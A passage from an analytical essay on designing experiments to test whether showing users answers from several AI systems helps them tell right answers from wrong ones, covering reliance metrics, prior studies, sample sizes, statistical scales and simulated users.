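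All three changes lowered F, but highlighting and leaving the answer unstated also lowered H. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the researchers' measure of appropriate reliance, the ratio of H to F. That result is shaky because the p-value was 0.04 and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

None of the changes significantly improved appropriate reliance when people estimated the beans. If any move towards the advice counts as acceptance, people accepted both good and bad advice less often when the final number was left out, with H falling from 0.91 to 0.67 and F from 0.85 to 0.57.

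Time on the task doesn't explain these results well. The disclaimer added the least time and had the best result on the logic questions. In the bean task, people spent almost twice as long on advice without a final number, relative to their time on their first answer, but did not rely on it more appropriately. A panel that users read for longer will not necessarily help them judge the answer better.

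A disclaimer takes almost no effort to add, so a panel should have to work better than one. On the logic questions, a disclaimer with the same wording under every answer raised Δ by 0.17. Some of that increase may be due to chance, and Bo and colleagues suspect that people learn to ignore a warning they see every day. Users might also get used to seeing disagreement, so a ten-minute experiment could overestimate the benefit of either a disclaimer or a panel.

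### Keeping the judgments separate

All these displays require the user to judge an answer after seeing it. Berger and colleagues propose a "hybrid confirmation tree" that avoids this step. A person and an AI answer the same question without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also answers without the AI's advice, breaks the tie.

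Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure on their ten datasets, using answers that people had given without AI help. In all ten, it was more accurate than people who got the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The gain ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points across the datasets.

The tree does better mainly because it uses more of the AI's answers. When the first person and the AI disagreed, the tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71% of cases where the AI was right and 53% where it was wrong. People who saw the AI's advice switched to it in only 34% and 20% of such cases. The tree is therefore only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with a gap of 18 percentage points compared with 14. On these rounded averages, the tree gets about 77% of cases right, about the same as the AI alone. It did beat the AI in some datasets, and a hospital may need a person to approve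 each decision anyway.

The tree also takes more work, because a second person had to break the tie in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. And it needs people who can answer the question themselves. When Berger and colleagues compared it with AI advice that came with explanations, the tree did worse in 3 of 16 comparisons. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task people got right only 51% of the time without help.

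The traveller is in a similar position. If she and a friend are both guessing about the battery, and A is right 80% of the time, the tree gives the right answer only 65% of the time. If their errors are independent, each of them has to be right at least two-thirds of the time for the tree to match A. Someone who asks an assistant because she has no idea of the answer won't be right that often.

A consumer could use AI systems instead of people. If A and B answer separately, and C breaks the tie when they disagree, she gets the same answer as from a majority vote of all three. If she has no prior view, independent aggregation is therefore equivalent to seeing the majority answer without the individual votes.

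She would do better still to accept the answer when A and B agree and call the airline when they differ. If A and B are independent and each right 80% of the time, and the airline is always right, she would be right 96% of the time and have to call about 32% of the time. If her own guess took B's place, she would be right 90% of the time and have to call half the time.

Cohen and colleagues calculated the results of another alternative, "selective automation", in which the AI settles some of the visual puzzles without a person. It would have kept 95.0% of the AI's correct answers and recovered from 31.2% of its errors. With the AI right 60% of the time, it would have solved 69.5% of the puzzles, compared with 60.5% for students who saw the AI's probabilities. Only the students' figure was measured in a test, but the gap is a reason not to assume that showing useful information to the user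 is the best way to use it.

### The consumer's question and the designer's

A traveller deciding whether to pay for Model Council needs to compare the panel with the assistant she uses now on how many right decisions she makes, how bad her mistakes are and how much time each takes. It doesn't matter to her whether the panel helps by proposing better answers, making her cautious or revealing disagreements. An experiment that makes this comparison should present the single answer as she would really see it, including the warning to double-check it. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that the major platforms already display such a warning.

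If the panel proposes the majority's answer, Δ is less useful for this comparison because the two groups sometimes judge different answers. In the example with three independent systems, A and the majority give the same answer on 84% of questions. Researchers could compare Δ on those questions and report right decisions on all questions.

A designer who already runs three systems and is deciding whether to show users the votes needs to test the majority answer both with and without the votes displayed. The proposed answers are identical in both conditions, so a change in H, F or Δ must come from the display. If the panel also prints the full answers, she needs to test the screen with three answers from A as well, to rule out the effect of length. A designer who runs only one system should first find out whether a hedge, a score or a disclaimer would help users as much as adding two more systems.

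To test Microsoft's two-model Council this way, a program would have to pick one model's answer to show both groups and show the other model's answer to only one group.

The user and the designer can reach different conclusions from the same data. In the example with hidden and visible votes, the user makes more right decisions with the panel and its visible votes than with A alone, so she should switch to the panel. But she would do even better if the designer hid the votes, unless accepting a wrong answer is more than four times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

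## Estimating the change in Δ in an experiment

To find out whether showing the votes helps, a researcher can give one group of users A's answer alone and another group the same answer with the panel, then compare Δ between the two groups:

Change in Δ = Δ(panel) − Δ(single answer) = [H(panel) − H(single)] − [F(panel) − F(single)]

In the hypothetical battery experiment, H fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and F from 0.80 to 0.50, so the change in Δ is −0.15 − (−0.30) = 0.15.

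### The nearest existing tests

Searches in October 2026 found no experiment that measured the change in Δ between showing people one confident answer and showing them answers from several independent AI systems. Tsuchiya and Baba randomly assigned people to see one AI or several, but they drew different AIs for each participant, so the two groups did not judge the same proposed answers. Gor and colleagues gave every team two helpers and had no single-answer group. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) showed people ten outputs from one model, and some participants took consistency as a sign of accuracy. But only five participants answered its factual question (who invented the lightbulb), too few to estimate H or F.

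The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues used random assignment and showed both groups the same proposed answers, though the extra assessments came from the same model. Across all cars, showing those assessments raised H from 69.8% to 74.7% and F from 58.1% to 64.2%, so Δ fell by 0.012, from 0.117 to 0.105. If the 3,840 decisions are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in Δ is roughly −0.08 to 0.06. A gain of 0.15 from this display is therefore very unlikely, but a gain of 0.05 is still possible.

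*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) studied what happened when people sought second opinions for themselves. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time, while a browser extension logged the pages they visited. People who visited more AI sources, such as other chatbots or AI search summaries, were more likely to choose the chatbot's answer when it was right, but not significantly more or less likely to choose it when it was wrong.

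Taken at face value, this means that second opinions from AI raised H and left F about the same. But the people who looked for them may have differed from the rest in other ways, and the extension did not record the other AI systems' answers. The researchers had also written most of the questions to exploit weaknesses common among chatbots, so a second AI may often have repeated the first one's mistake.

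### A complete trial

A direct test would start with a few hundred questions that users might really ask, and with correct answers that experts establish without seeing the AI systems' answers. Mishra and colleagues had three car experts establish prices this way. Correct answers can also go out of date. Yazan and colleagues asked six questions, including which country has the most forest per person, and the correct answer to that one changed soon after the experiment ended.

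The researchers would then put every question to named versions of systems A, B and C on the same day and save the replies. They could not rely on old collections of AI errors. Yazan and colleagues had planned to reuse questions that chatbots had answered incorrectly, but found that newer models answered most of them correctly.

The experiment should also use mistakes that A makes in normal use. Yazan and colleagues sampled their chatbot repeatedly until they had both a correct and an incorrect answer to each question. This prevents differences in difficulty from distorting a comparison of right and wrong answers, but it would make a panel look more useful than it is. If A usually gets a question right, B and C probably do too, so they would contradict A's rare mistake on it more often than they contradict its typical mistakes.

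Each participant should see only one type of display, and A's answer should be worded the same in both groups. Participants could accept the answer, reject it or check it first. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a study with a similar format. People saw a claim and an AI's verdict on it, could click to reveal two passages of evidence, and then accepted or declined the verdict.

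Participants also need an incentive to judge answers correctly. Mishra and colleagues paid a fixed £2.50, so careful participants earned no more than careless ones. Participants in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) judged eight AI answers and earned $3.00 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

How much participants gain or lose for each kind of decision also affects H and F. If both kinds of mistake cost a participant 25 cents, she earns the most by accepting any answer she thinks is more likely right than wrong. If accepting a wrong answer costs her $1.00 and rejecting a correct one still costs 25 cents, she should accept only answers she thinks are at least 80% likely to be right. The second scheme is closer to the situation of someone asking about drug interactions. Participants should also have to spend time or money to check an answer.

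### How many decisions are enough

If n₁ is the number of decisions about correct answers and n₀ the number about incorrect ones, and all the decisions are independent, then the standard error of Δ is:

SE(Δ) = √(H(1 − H)/n₁ + F(1 − F)/n₀)

Suppose each group in the battery experiment makes 1,000 decisions and A is right 90% of the time, so n₁ = 900 and n₀ = 100.

Single answer: √(0.95 × 0.05/900 + 0.80 × 0.20/100) ≈ 0.041

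Panel: √(0.80 × 0.20/900 + 0.50 × 0.50/100) ≈ 0.052

The standard error of the change is √(0.041² + 0.052²), or about 0.066. The 95% confidence interval for the change of 0.15 runs from 0.02 to 0.28, so the panel could be anywhere from nearly useless to extremely helpful.

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from F, because each group judged only 100 incorrect answers. Having each group judge 900 more correct answers would lower the standard error only from 0.066 to 0.065. If instead half of the 1,000 answers were incorrect, the standard error would fall to 0.035, and the interval would run from 0.08 to 0.22.

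Experimenters over-sample wrong answers because doing so reduces the number of decisions they need. With H and F near the values in the example, an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.05 requires about 3,900 decisions per group if half the answers are wrong, and about 13,600 if one in ten is. At 12 decisions per person, that is about 325 people per group in the first case and over 1,100 in the second. Paying participants $5 each would cost about $3,250 for the two groups in the smaller experiment, which many research teams can easily afford.

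Over-sampling does not in itself bias H or F, as long as the researchers pick at random from A's correct answers and at random from its incorrect ones. Choosing questions because the systems disagree on them in an interesting way would bias both rates.

Over-sampling errors may make participants more cautious about all the AI's answers, because they notice that it is often wrong. This would leave the panel less room to help. In the battery experiment, extra caution accounted for nearly all of the rise in Δ. If frequent errors had already made the single-answer group as cautious as the panel group, showing the panel would have raised Δ much less. An experiment with many errors could therefore greatly underestimate how much the panel would help ordinary, trusting users.

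Participants would also see more disagreement than in normal use. With the traveller's three independent systems, the share of split questions would rise from 48% to 66% if half of A's answers were wrong. People might pay less attention to splits that appear so often.

Researchers can test for this cheaply by adding groups that see errors at the natural rate. These groups would be too small to measure F well, but they would judge enough correct answers to measure H. With 1,000 decisions and A right 90% of the time, the standard error of H in the single-answer group is only 0.7 percentage points. If H is much higher in a group with the natural error rate than in the corresponding group with extra errors, the extra errors have changed people's behaviour.

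### Repeated answers and the choice of questions

The formula above treats 1,000 decisions as if 1,000 people had each made one. In practice, about 80 people might each make 12, and a trusting person will tend to accept all 12 answers.

Looking only at accuracy makes this easy to miss. Yazan and colleagues found that participants varied a lot in how often they agreed with the chatbot but hardly at all in overall accuracy. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, so accepting everything raised a person's accuracy on the correct answers by as much as it lowered it on the incorrect ones.

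A simple solution is to calculate H, F and Δ for each person and then compare the average Δ in the two groups, using the spread among people to get the standard error. Trusting people have a high H and a high F, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the difference between trusting and suspicious people. The remaining variation is in how well people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. If true Δ varied among people with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the change in Δ would rise from 0.035 to about 0.04 in the experiment with half the answers wrong. Mishra and colleagues used the same approach for accuracy, recalculating their main comparisons from one score per participant.

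Questions can vary even more than people. In the used-car experiment, the cars' difficulty had a standard deviation of 0.93 on the log-odds scale. If people judged a typical car correctly 65% of the time, they would be right about 42% of the time on a car one standard deviation harder and 82% of the time on a car one standard deviation easier.

Both groups see the same questions, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out, but differences in how much the panel helps on each question do not. For example, C's reasoning might expose A's mistake about one battery but be useless for another. Suppose the panel's effect on acceptance varies across wrong answers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 8 wrong answers, the change in F then has a standard error of at least 7 points (20 ÷ √8), however many people take part. With 100 wrong answers, the minimum is 2 points.

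Using many questions and showing each to a few people is therefore better than showing everyone the same short list. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* gave every participant the same four questions, plus four drawn at random from a larger set. The analysis should then account for the sampling of both people and questions. Mishra et al. and Yazan et al. used statistical models that allow some questions to be harder than others. But these models assume that the display or chatbot style has the same effect on every question, so they may overstate how certain we can be that the results apply to new questions.

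### Probabilities or log-odds

Researchers usually analyse yes-or-no decisions with logistic regression, which works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1 and a log-odds of about 1.39. On this scale, the result of the battery experiment reverses.

| | Single answer | Panel | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H − F (Δ) | 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | +0.15 |
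| Log-odds of H − log-odds of F | 2.94 − 1.39 ≈ 1.56 | 1.39 − 0 ≈ 1.39 | −0.17 |

In a logistic regression, a researcher would test whether the display improves discrimination by including an interaction between the display and whether the answer is correct. Here the interaction coefficient is −0.17, so a researcher who looked only at its sign would conclude that the panel made people slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though the gap between H and F doubled.

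Both calculations are correct. Log-odds stretch differences near 0 and 1 even more than d′ does, so the fall in H from 0.95 to 0.80 is larger in log-odds than the fall in F from 0.80 to 0.50.

Researchers should estimate the change in Δ on the probability scale, because H and F determine how many wrong decisions people make. They can fit a logistic model if they use it to predict H and F in each group and then calculate the change in Δ from those predictions. They can get a confidence interval by repeating the calculation on many random resamples of the people and questions. They should also report H and F for each group.

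Probabilities also make the size of an effect easier to understand. Mishra and colleagues report that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, which corresponded to a rise of only 2.9 percentage points in the share of correct decisions.

### Asking for the user's own answer first

An experimenter could ask everyone to answer each question before seeing A's reply, as most studies of reliance do, but this might make them warier.

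A staged design shows each person A's answer first and the panel second. Cohen and colleagues used a similar design with 27 people solving visual puzzles. Participants were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. This design needs fewer participants because it compares each person's decisions before and after seeing the panel. But if the panel always comes second, people may ignore it because they have just committed to a decision, and the researchers could not tell whether this had happened or the panel was simply not useful.

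A better option is to add a third group that answers the questions without AI. Its answers show how often people would have reached A's answer anyway, and nobody in the main groups has to write down a guess. Berger and colleagues used such control groups to estimate how often people followed advice in datasets that had no first answers. They set the acceptance rate for a case to zero when people seemed to move away from the AI's answer. This can raise the average because it removes chance errors in only one direction, so a new experiment should keep the negative values.

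### How to score checking

Suppose that members of the panel group respond as follows, and that those who check always find the right answer.

| First response | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept at once | 70% | 40% |
| Check first | 20% | 40% |
| Reject at once | 10% | 20% |

If the researchers score the final decision, H is 0.90, F is 0.40 and Δ is 0.50. If they count every check as a rejection, H falls to 0.70, F stays at 0.40 and Δ falls to 0.30. If they leave out the answers that people checked, H is 0.88 and F is 0.67, so Δ is 0.21.

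The final decision is the best one to score, because it determines whether the traveller packs the battery. Excluding cases where people checked the answer is the worst choice, because the panel may have helped most in those cases. Researchers should also report how often people checked correct and incorrect answers and how long it took, since a display could raise Δ by leading people to check the airline's website for every question, which would not save them much work.

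For the experiment to be realistic, participants must be able to check answers during it. Yazan and colleagues provided a web search button and let people use any other source. Of their 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Participants were not detectably more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. The experiment should measure whether a panel improves on this by getting people to check more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones.

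### Learning over repeated use

A short experiment mostly captures first impressions. MIT News describes a study in which people used chatbots to judge news stories. The researchers classed one-fifth of participants as "Dependency Developers", who gradually shifted from relying on themselves to passively accepting the AI's guidance. If users of a single assistant shift this way, H and F will both approach 1 and Δ will approach 0. A panel might slow the shift by interrupting users with disagreements, or users might learn to ignore it. To find out, researchers would have to bring people back over several weeks and estimate the change in Δ in the last session as well as the first.

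Researchers also have to decide how much feedback to give. Mishra and colleagues gave none, so their participants couldn't learn whether disagreement was a useful warning. But telling people the right answer after every question would be unrealistic. If the traveller packs a battery that needed approval, she may find out at security, but if she leaves a permitted battery at home, she may never learn that A was right. A realistic long-term experiment would therefore reveal a larger share of wrong acceptances than of wrong rejections, which might make people more suspicious over time.

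### Simulated users

Language models could stand in for participants at very little cost. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, October 2026) tested this idea against an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I. In that experiment, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. The published results give the share who relied on the AI for five subject areas and three levels of certainty.

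The most accurate simulated user, the model Mistral Small, missed these 15 rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points and the differences between subjects by an average of 8.3 points. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the experiment with 50 new people would give an average error of about 3.5 points. Even assuming no difference between subjects would have given an error of only 4.6 points.

The results for wording are more relevant to panels, because they show how closely simulated users match people's responses to a change in what the screen says. People relied on the AI about 77 percentage points more often when it sounded certain than when it sounded doubtful. Mistral Small's estimates of this effect were off by 45.5 points on average. For college mathematics, human reliance fell from 90.1% to 14.6% as the wording became less certain, while the model's fell from 43.2% to 13.5%. Errors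 this large mean that researchers could not use the model in place of people to detect a 15-point change in Δ.

Wang and Hu tested open models with up to 72 billion parameters and none of the leading commercial ones, so newer systems may do better. They also had only one human study to compare with, and its published data do not include individual decisions. The simulation had no answer key, so it could not measure H, F or Δ.

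More capable models may imitate people's reactions to wording better, but they create another problem for measuring Δ. A strong model can often answer the battery question itself, so it might reject A's wrong "yes" because it knows how to calculate watt-hours, with or without the panel. It might also accept A's mistakes because it makes the same ones. In either case, its H and F would reflect what the model knows about batteries rather than what a traveller who doesn't know the answer would do.
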